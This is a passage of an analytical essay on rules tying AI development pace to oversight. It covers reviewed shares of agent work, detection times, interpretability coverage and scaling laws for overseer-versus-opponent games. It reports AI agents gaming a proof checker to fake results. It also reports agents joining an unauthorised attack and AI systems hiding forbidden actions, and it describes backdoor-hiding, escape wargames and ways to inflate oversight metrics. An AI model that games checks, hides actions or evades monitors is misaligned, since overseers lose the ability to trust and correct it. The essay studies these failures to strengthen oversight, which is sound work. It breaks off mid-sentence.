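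Häggström's other complaint is that Amodei recommends that every company wait 60 to 90 days but won't do so alone. Amodei's reason is practical. He says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Gould and Bostock's estimate for a 60-day wait is about four months. A company that waited alone could lose its entire lead, and someone else might build superintelligence almost as soon. Häggström thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. They disagree partly about ethics and partly about whether one company's restraint would slow the others or only take that company out of the race.

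A short trial can still show, for example, whether researchers keep to the rule and how often they ask for exceptions. But 14 days is too short to show whether 60 are enough, because some problems could take a month to appear. Parekh reports that Amodei describes the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop the wait if it proved inconvenient. Publishing the results would make that harder to do quietly.

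## How much AI-run research people still review

Throughput measures show whether people check AI-run research, whereas a waiting period only gives them time to do it. The most direct measure is the reviewed share, the proportion of AI-made work that a person has looked over. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on how people work with agents, and some of these come close to a reviewed share.

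### OpenAI's September figures

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports measurements from the company's research organisation, mostly for January to August.

| Quantity | Period | Figure |
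|---|---|---|
| Agent work per workday of human labour | Mid-August | 3.1 workdays (less than 1 before June) |
| Median researcher's use of agents, at the prices customers pay | Mid-August | Over $600 a day |
| The same for a researcher at the 90th percentile | Mid-August | Over $7,000 a day |
| Experiments per active experimenter | August | Highest since tracking began in January 2025 |
| Successful 4–8 hour tasks in which a person intervened | January to July | Over half |
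| High-level planning as a share of agents' output | January to August | "Minimal" |

Only the last two rows concern human involvement. OpenAI also says, without giving figures, that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The ratio also gives a rough idea of the reviewing load. Agents work almost 25 hours for each person's eight-hour day, so if everyone spent one hour a day checking, each person would have to review almost 25 hours of agent work in that hour. Anthropic's research organisation had a ratio of 19 to 1 at about the same time, though the two companies may count differently.

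The figure on interventions is harder to interpret. The hours refer to how long a task would take a person, so in up to half of the successful tasks, an agent did about half a day's work or more without anyone stepping in. Someone may still have read the result carefully. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably needed a person's attention most.

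### Approvals and interruptions

Researchers sometimes interrupt an agent only to help it, for example by telling it where to find a file, so the number of interventions can overstate how much they check its work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 cases in which people interrupted Claude Code. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

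This makes a drop in interventions hard to interpret. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude may have needed less help, or staff may have come to trust it and watched it less closely.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude, but in a different way. In its view, people don't have to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters.

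That is a serious objection to using the reviewed share, because a person who clicks through a hundred harmless edits may be a worse overseer than one who ignores them and stops the agent from deleting a database. But the 9% doesn't show that people interrupted at the right moments, and the reviewed share does at least show how much work nobody looked at.

Anthropic also studied customers who build their own agents on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, which are the hardest to check. These figures come from Claude's classifications, and customers may review work later in ways Anthropic can't see.

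The length of unattended work is easier to measure. Half of all Claude Code turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier.

### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic measured their own agents. The main outside measurement is METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, which looks at how fast the work is speeding up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

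The estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before relies on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

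Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

An estimate this uncertain is a poor basis for triggering a rule. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low but thought the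 models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. With a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can tell whether a company is above or below a threshold of 2. Outsiders have even less information because of Anthropic's redactions, which the company told METR were meant to avoid helping other developers go faster.

A speed-up in progress says little about oversight until someone converts it into an amount of work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a rough attempt. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. Her reasoning has three steps:

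- Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. For AI to double the overall pace through better algorithms alone, researchers must find them about two to three times as fast.
- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times.
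- The easiest ideas go first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as people could do without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but this is weak supporting evidence because people are bad at estimating their own productivity. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of this problem.

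Cotra's tenfold figure compares researchers with and without AI, whereas the example lab's agents produce ten times as much as they did a year earlier. Her estimate still suggests that the example's scale is realistic.

### Metrics that concern oversight

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated AI research, ten of which concern oversight. The table groups these ten by whether they relate to the oversight a company achieves, its capacity for oversight or the demand for it.

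| Metric | What it bears on | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in AI-made work, by level of review | Achieved, demand | Later checks miss some defects |
| AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | Achieved, demand | Staff may understate it |
| How researchers spend their time | Achieved | Time doesn't show mental effort |
| Number and performance of researchers | Achieved, capacity | Hiring changes for many reasons |
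| Staff reports on how much AI helps | Capacity | Subjective |
| Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Capacity | Artificial setting |
| People working with AI, compared with AI alone | Demand | Depends on the people's skill |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Demand | Models may recognise a test |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Demand | Undetected attempts go uncounted |
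| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Demand | Practice may differ from the list |

The defect records are particularly useful. For a random selection of code changes, analyses and training logs, the company would note whether a person reviewed the work and how, how much AI helped with the review, and when anyone discovered a defect. A company that kept such records could calculate two throughput measures from them, the reviewed share and the detection time. Its time records would supply the reviewer hours for another, the number of agent actions per reviewer hour:

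**reviewed share = AI-made work that a person checked ÷ all AI-made work**

**reviewing load = agent actions ÷ hours people spend reviewing**

**detection time = when a person notices an event − when it began**

The share of AI-run research that people review at the example lab falls from 50% to 6% over the year because the agents' output grows much faster than the number of reviewers.

Suppose the lab's agents take a million actions a week at the start of the year, and its 100 reviewers each spend 20 hours a week reviewing. The reviewing load is then 500 actions per reviewer hour, which leaves about seven seconds for each action. By the end of the year, the load is almost 4,200 actions per reviewer hour, which leaves less than a second for each. Nobody could read that fast, so most actions go unseen even if the lab reports a high reviewed share.

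Code changes are the easiest work to measure this way, because the systems programmers use usually record who approved a change and when. Experiments are harder to measure because a reviewer might read the code, inspect the data or just look at the conclusion, and two companies could count different things as a review. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that a review can be anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit.

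### Half an hour at a simulated conference

The share of records reviewed doesn't measure how quickly people review them. A reviewer who reads every record a week late still reaches 100%, even if the damage took only an hour. A Google DeepMind experiment shows how short the time for useful review can be.

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes an experiment in which Davide Paglieri and five colleagues gave 100 AI agents 71 mathematical problems, some of them unsolved. They posted the paper on 3 September 2026, according to tbreak. The researchers told the agents that they were attending a scientific conference and forbade them to cheat. The agents could post on a message board, write to each other and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof that passed an automated checker.

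According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, the run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the checker that let it redefine the symbols in a theorem, so that an unproved statement became trivially true while the text of the theorem stayed the same. Other agents found the fake proofs in the library and copied the method. In 27 minutes, the agents had fake proofs for the remaining 34 problems.

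Fourteen of the 100 agents cheated, five of them after hesitating. Another 24 objected, and some reported the flaw through a feedback channel that they believed led to the organisers. Nobody was monitoring the channel during the run, and the researchers read the complaints afterwards, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The other 62 agents never noticed and kept working on problems that were disappearing from the pool.

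Agents therefore detected the cheating while it was going on, but humans took longer to detect it than the whole event lasted. That delay would have been easy to shorten. Someone on duty with an alert on the feedback channel could have paused the run, whereas someone checking the channel periodically would probably have been too late. The chance that a check falls within a given 27 minutes is 45% with hourly checks and under 6% with checks every eight hours.

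The run shows how fast a problem can spread among agents that share their work, and The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. It doesn't show how fast DeepMind can react when it is trying to stop the cheating, because the researchers weren't trying to. The harm didn't last, since the researchers could throw out the fake proofs. If the agents had been preparing training data, the same half hour could have affected a new model.

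Real incidents have lasted longer. Investigators counted about 1,200 OpenAI agents on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). On 20 July, a week later, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training, though it may have noticed parts of the problem sooner. In June, OpenAI's agents had left 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. Clark reports that their activity plummeted a day after OpenAI found out, so most of any delay in that case must have come before OpenAI knew.

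Detection time is a flawed measure because it leaves out problems that nobody finds. Suppose the example lab has ten serious incidents, finds four within an hour and never finds the other six. Its average detection time is under an hour, which looks excellent. If it improves and finds two more after a month, the average rises to about ten days. A rule should therefore use the share of incidents that people notice within a set time, such as an hour. The lab can know that share only for incidents it stages itself, since it doesn't know how many real ones it has missed.

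The time limit should depend on how quickly agents can do damage that is hard to undo. If the next model's agents work twice as fast, people would have half as long to notice a problem. In the rule O ≥ f(C), f therefore rises with C, and a company can estimate how steeply by timing its agents.

### Raising the share without checking more

Suppose a rule requires the example lab to review half of its agents' output at the end of the year, when its 120 reviewers can properly review 6%. They would have to approve work 8.3 times as fast, so a 25-minute review would have to take three minutes.

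Reviewers can rush approvals without intending to cheat. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep getting requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. An auditor could compare the time each review took with the size of the change and look at how often reviewers asked for corrections. These checks would catch the laziest approvals, but a reviewer can leave a window open without reading it. Planting faults in the work and checking whether reviewers find them is a better test of attention.

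A lab could also review only the easy work. Suppose agents make 1,000 code changes in a week, 900 of them routine and 100 affecting how the lab trains or monitors its models. If people check 500 routine changes and none of the others, the reviewed share is 50%. A lab might do this unintentionally, because easy changes are quicker to read. Letting an auditor choose the sample at random would prevent it.

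The least obvious way to inflate the reviewed share is to bundle changes. A lab that reviews 60 of 1,000 changes has a reviewed share of 6%. If its agents combine the other 940 into 60 large changes, the share rises to 50% (60 of 120), even though people have read no more code. Weighting each change by its length would prevent this, but agents could then pad the changes that people review. Weighting by the agent hours behind each change may work better, since computing logs record those hours and padding takes time too.

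The lab might also want to count reviews by AI. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, runs an AI classifier on agent actions that need judgement. Cursor reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that agents can often find a safer route on their own, so only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption for the user. Users therefore get far fewer approval requests, and may well pay more attention to those that remain. But if a classifier's approval counted as a review, the lab could report that 100% of its work was reviewed even if no person had checked any of it. A rule should require separate figures for work that people checked alone, work they checked with AI's help, and work that only AI checked.

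### What a minimum share would do to the pace

A minimum reviewed share restricts how much work agents can do, as does a limit on agent output per safety worker. Without a rule, the example lab's agents would produce 1,000 units of output at the end of the year, but its reviewers could check only 60, or 180 if better tools tripled their speed.

| Minimum reviewed share | Most output allowed, same reviewing speed | Most output allowed, tripled reviewing speed |
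|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 1,000 (no limit in practice) |
| 20% | 300 | 900 |
| 50% | 120 | 360 |
| 100% | 60 | 180 |

If at least 50% of agent output had to be reviewed, that output could grow by only 20% over the year, the same rate as the number of reviewers. This ties capabilities to oversight much more closely than reserving a share of compute or staff for oversight would. The lab would also have a strong reason to invest in reviewing tools, because tripling the speed of review would triple the output it could use.

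The rule would reduce progress less than it reduces output. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, the rate at which the lab finds better algorithms rises with the square root of labour. If we count agent output as the lab's research labour, a cut from 1,000 units to 120 would leave the lab finding better algorithms at about 35% of the speed it would have without the rule. With the faster tools, it would be 60%. The lab would presumably give up its least useful work first, so the real slowdown should be milder. Growth in overall capabilities would slow even less, because training compute could keep increasing.

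A minimum reviewed share that covered only some of the work would probably shift research to the work it didn't cover. OpenAI reported a similar shift in August, after it restricted research on its Astra model to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power it allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59%, but increases for other models made up about 85% of the drop. If a minimum applied only to the newest model, the example lab could likewise move research to the previous one, with no one checking it.

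Applying the same minimum to everything would take reviewers' attention away from other work, though, because they would have to read half of all the throwaway code that research agents write for experiments that fail, which is much of what the agents produce. The permission lists that Chan and colleagues propose suggest an alternative in which a company would list the actions that need the most care, such as starting a large training run or changing the system that monitors agents. People would review all of these and a random sample of everything else.

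Suppose such actions make up 10 of the example lab's 1,000 units, and reviewing them properly takes four times the usual effort. They would use 40 units of the lab's reviewing capacity and leave 20 for the other 990, enough to review about 2% of them. The lab would review only 3% of all units, but that would include every action on the list, and the lab wouldn't have to slow down. The weak point is the list, because an agent trying to hide a backdoor (a secret way into a system) could put it in a change that isn't on the list, and people would review only about one in 50 of those.

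## Targets for how much of a model can be explained

People can read every line an agent writes and still miss a hidden aim. Interpretability researchers look for such aims inside the model. A rule could therefore set a target for interpretability coverage, the share of a model's internal workings or behaviour that researchers can explain. For instance, a company might have to explain 90% of its newest model before training a more capable one. But published figures for coverage range from about 3% to about 97%, depending on the definition.

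### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer run, he hoped for a checkup like a brain scan that would probably find a wide range of faults in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years.

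The goal sets a date but doesn't specify a unit of measurement. "Most" suggests more than half, but nobody has a complete list of a model's problems, so nobody can calculate what share of them a tool detects.

Amodei also writes in the essay that Anthropic had found over 30 million features, internal patterns that correspond to concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Dividing the first number by the second gives a rough coverage figure of about 3% at most.

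On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was giving more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. For years the team had mainly tried to understand the mechanisms of models fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. One reason for the change is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning reveals less.

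This change keeps the 2025 goal, because detecting a problem doesn't require a full explanation of the model. A radiologist can find a tumour without knowing how the rest of the brain works. Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* instead defends pursuing full understanding, partly because researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful accounts of circuits, the groups of parts that carry out a step of a model's computation.

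### The share of activity reconstructed

As a model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as long lists of numbers called activations. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes activations hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

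A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to untangle the overlap. It converts the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them set to zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few that remain. One feature that Anthropic found this way stood for genres of music that express discontent. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard training objective, which the autoencoder has to make as small as possible:

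**‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of feature strengths)**

Here x is the original activity and x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. λ sets the balance between them.

The simplest definition of coverage measures how close the reconstruction comes:

**variance explained = 1 − (squared reconstruction error ÷ variance of the original activity)**

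Two outsiders with the same autoencoder and the same text will get the same score. But a record score wouldn't mean much by itself, because researchers can raise it by letting more features be active at once, which tends to make them harder to understand. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) compared autoencoders with 32 and 128 active features. In two standard designs, those with 128 tended to be less interpretable, but a new design avoided nearly all of the loss.

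An average over all text also hides rare events. Suppose a model's intention to sabotage its task makes up 5% of the variance on one token in 100,000. An autoencoder that misses this intention completely would explain 89.99995% of the overall variance instead of 90%.

### The share of performance kept

Researchers can also substitute the reconstruction for the real activity and see how well the model still works. They measure performance by the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For comparison, they also set the activity to zero. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses the resulting score, known as loss recovered:

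**loss recovered = (loss at zero − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss at zero − original loss)**

The scores are usually high. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 92% to 97% for autoencoders with about 64,000 features on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba.

Loss-recovered scores are high partly because setting the activity to zero damages a model so badly. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12 with the activity set to zero and 2.4 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction has recovered 96% of the loss, yet the rise from 2.0 to 2.4 could be the difference between a current model and a much older one. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually cut a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. In a reply, Leo Gao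 agreed that loss recovered gives "misleadingly big numbers" and preferred to express the drop as lost compute. Nanda replied that this conversion is hard to do well.

Newer autoencoders may lose less than those from 2024, but the objection to the score is still serious for a pacing rule. If the reconstruction performs like an older model, the missing few percent may include whatever makes the new model more capable, which is the part overseers understand least.

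### The share of features with a good label

A reconstruction explains little until someone knows what its features mean. There are too many features for people to label by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a pipeline in which language models label them. One model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a label describing it. A judge then uses the label to predict which new passages will activate the feature. The label's score is the share of predictions that are correct.

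On Qwen3-8B, the scores were between 69% and 76%. These are averages across features, so they don't show what share of features have a good label. With a score of 76%, every feature could have a label that works 76% of the time, or half could have perfect labels and the other half labels that work 52% of the time. If the pass mark were 75%, coverage would be 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

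The Qwen3-8B results also include a test of whether the features are useful. Researchers look for the features behind an unwanted association, such as the one between gender and profession, and delete them from a classifier. The score is positive if the classifier gets better and negative if it gets worse.

| Autoencoder for Qwen3-8B | Loss recovered | Label score | Removal of unwanted associations |
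|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A, least data | 92.3% | 69.0% | 0.21 |
| Configuration A, 100 times as much data | 95.8% | 76.3% | −0.15 |
| Configuration B, 100 times as much data | 96.6% | 74.0% | −0.39 |

More data improved both coverage scores, but the usefulness score went from positive to negative. But the usefulness test is noisy. In configuration B with the least data, the score was 0.05 or −0.34 depending only on how the researchers chose the data. It is therefore safer to conclude that the coverage scores don't predict usefulness than that higher coverage reduces it.

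Anthropic researchers Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) found another conflict between scores. They wrote in *Circuits Updates* that many features are "boring" for safety purposes because they track things like syntax, and they tried averaging a model's activity over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. A judge model picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using the averaged features, compared with 95% using ordinary features. But the judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of the turn 77% of the time.

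Some researchers think the field should go back to studying individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job (counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

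The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman took a particular interest in this work while OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a possible acquisition or partnership. Cammarata calls the thesis a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The percentages depend on how strong a neuron's response must be to count and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata warns against optimising a single score.

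Even if the 97% is right, someone could understand every neuron on its own without understanding what the model is doing in a particular case. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested how useful single neurons are for safety. They helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which work without anyone having to explain the neurons.

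### Turning activity into text

Since May 2026, Anthropic has had a tool that describes a model's activity in ordinary sentences. To build it, researchers make three copies of a model (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). They record activations from the first copy, which they leave unchanged, train the second to describe an activation in words, and train the third to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

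The tool can reveal things that a model doesn't write down. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the tool's descriptions suggested in 16% of cases that Claude suspected it was being tested, though Claude never wrote this. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations. The low figure for real conversations is encouraging, because a tool that found suspicion everywhere would be useless. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe using the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and confirming their findings with independent methods.

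Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such tools, but according to Lindsey the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their descriptions are sometimes wrong. In one case, the tool reported that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the text, but a false statement about a model's reasoning is much harder to check. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements.

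The training method is partly responsible, because it rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful explanation. A description could identify an activation well enough to rebuild it without explaining what the activation does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this criticism and considers what it means for safety checks. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) provides some evidence for it. Scores on every test of auditing ability improved early in training, but extended training could lower some of them. A company that reported only the reconstruction score might show steady progress while its tool became less useful to auditors. The same paper also found that changes to the method reduced the number of false claims.

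Another reason is that the tool writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. At 300 tokens per activation, describing a 100,000-token transcript would take 30 million tokens. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied 4.7 million descriptions to see which positions auditors should inspect for hidden instructions in a text and for attempts at concealment. On three of four datasets, describing 5% of positions kept nearly all of the success rate. That would cut the 30 million tokens to 1.5 million, although the reduction depended on the kind of audit.

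### The share of planted problems found

In a blind audit, one team secretly gives a model a problem and another team tries to find it. The coverage figure is then an outcome measure:

**audit success = audits that identify the planted problem ÷ all audits**

Testing whether people can find problems deliberately planted in a model comes closest to Anthropic's 2025 goal, because the testers then have a list of problems to check the findings against. In his essay, Amodei described an exercise in which several teams worked out what was wrong with a model, some using interpretability tools.

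The 2026 version was harder. Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An AI agent acted as the auditor and won if it found that motivation. In earlier experiments, some tools had helped auditors win by tracing a model's habits back to its training data. This time the auditor had no access to the training data, because in a real case the data responsible might be very rare or might not exist.

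The auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but the success rate is still low, and the model was small, fairly old and had conspicuous habits. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment.

Repeating the audit might not help much. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of finding the right answer, ten attempts would find it at least once about 80% of the time. But the attempts would probably miss the same things, and the company would have up to ten different answers with no known correct answer to check them against.

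### How the example lab could reach 90%

Suppose a rule requires a lab to explain 90% of the variance in its newest model's activity. The lab can choose which layer to study and which text to run through the model.

| What the example lab measures (invented figures) | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| All layers, text from its agents' own work | 72% |
| The easiest layer, text from its agents' own work | 84% |
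| The easiest layer, ordinary web pages | 92% |

The lab passes without understanding anything new. An outside auditor could prevent this by choosing the layers and the text, which should include records of the agents' most important work.

If the rule counted labelled features instead, the lab could use broad labels. A judge given the label "text about computers" will often predict correctly when it has to tell programming passages from recipes, but it would fail if all the passages were about programming. According to the title of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in the scoring pipeline dominate the variation in such scores, so a rule would have to fix the whole pipeline, including the judge model and the passages. The lab could also discard every feature that it couldn't label. This would raise its label coverage to 100% but make its reconstruction worse, so an auditor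 should demand both scores for the same autoencoder.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable but will probably miss rare features. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, tests the labels of 200 randomly chosen features, and its larger dictionaries (lists of features) have about 49,000. A sample that size gives a fair estimate of how good the labels are on average, but in a larger dictionary it has about a 0.4% chance of including a particular feature, such as one for deceiving the user.

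Larger dictionaries also raise the scores. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4 and found that their measures of feature quality generally improved with size. This is progress, but it gives people more labels to read. At ten seconds each, reading 16 million labels would take about 44,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 people. A lab could therefore raise its coverage while people read a smaller share of the labels.

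The lab could also train the model itself to score well, which can be legitimate. Cammarata reports that ordinary changes to the design of an old image model made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. But if training directly rewarded a coverage score, the model could learn to move computations that are hard to explain into the part that the score leaves out. Something similar seems to happen when developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead. To guard against this, auditors would need to keep some of their tools from the lab so that it couldn't train against them.

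### Coverage as a gate today

None of these figures could serve as a gate now. Variance explained and loss recovered are easy to measure once an auditor has specified the details, but a company could score 97% on either and still miss the one pattern that mattered. Label scores depend too much on the scoring method. Audit success is the most meaningful of the four, but it is hard to set a threshold for it. A threshold of 80% would stop every company today if other models are as hard to audit as the one in Anthropic's game, and a threshold of 10% would let a company proceed when its auditors nearly always fail.

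There is also no evidence for how coverage should rise with capability, which is the function f in the rule O ≥ f(C). A model twice as capable might need much higher coverage, or just better coverage of a few dangerous tendencies. In 2025 Amodei thought it was too early to make interpretability tests compulsory because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. That still seems right, and the disclosures would be more useful if they included success rates from blind audits in which outsiders had planted the problems.

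Until those rates are much higher, interpretability can justify pausing development but not continuing it. If a tool finds signs that a model is deceiving its developers, and other methods confirm them, the company has a good reason to pause. Finding no such signs is much weaker evidence that it is safe to continue. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* rejects its author's earlier view that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In Anthropic's game, the auditor failed at least 85% of the time, even with the best tool available and the knowledge that there was something to find.

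## Experiments on how oversight fails as the capability gap grows

Anthropic's audit game produced a success rate for one auditor and one fairly old model. Setting a pacing rule also requires knowing how such a rate changes when models get stronger and their overseers don't. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this directly in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play games between an overseer and an opponent trying to get past it, and estimated the overseer's chance of success from the strength of both sides.

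### Two ratings for each model

Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other:

**chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d ÷ 400))**

Here d is the overseen model's rating minus the overseer's. The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24% of the time when the overseen model is 200 points ahead, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points ahead.

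Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in each game, one as the overseer and one as the opponent being overseen, because a model that is good at spotting deception isn't necessarily good at deceiving. They had every overseer play every opponent and chose the ratings that best fit the results.

They compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected game ratings to be flat for models too weak to play properly, rise in a straight line for stronger models, and flatten again for models that play perfectly, as most adults can at noughts and crosses. Ratings in a simple counting game followed this pattern. The slope of the rising part is the number of points a model gains in the game for each extra point of general ability.

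### Results of the four games

In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer is the judge who picks the winner. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, a model at a fictional AI company tries to escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the story and decides who won.

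| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Overseen side's rating | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the judge gained almost nothing from the debate. In the other games, the rate of about 10% is better than that of a random overseer, who would almost never win, but it is still far too low to rely on.

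These percentages assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data. The strongest of the 14 models, a version of GPT-4o, was only 274 points above the weakest, a small open model from Meta, so no pair in the experiments was 400 points apart.

In Backdoor Code, the overseen side improves faster than its overseers, mostly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. Working backdoors from strong models were no harder to spot than those from weak models, so this advantage should run out when models can write a working backdoor nearly every time.

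### Oversight in several steps

A weak model doesn't have to oversee a much stronger one directly. In chained oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. If both sides' ratings rise by one point for each point of general ability, the chance that all n steps succeed is:

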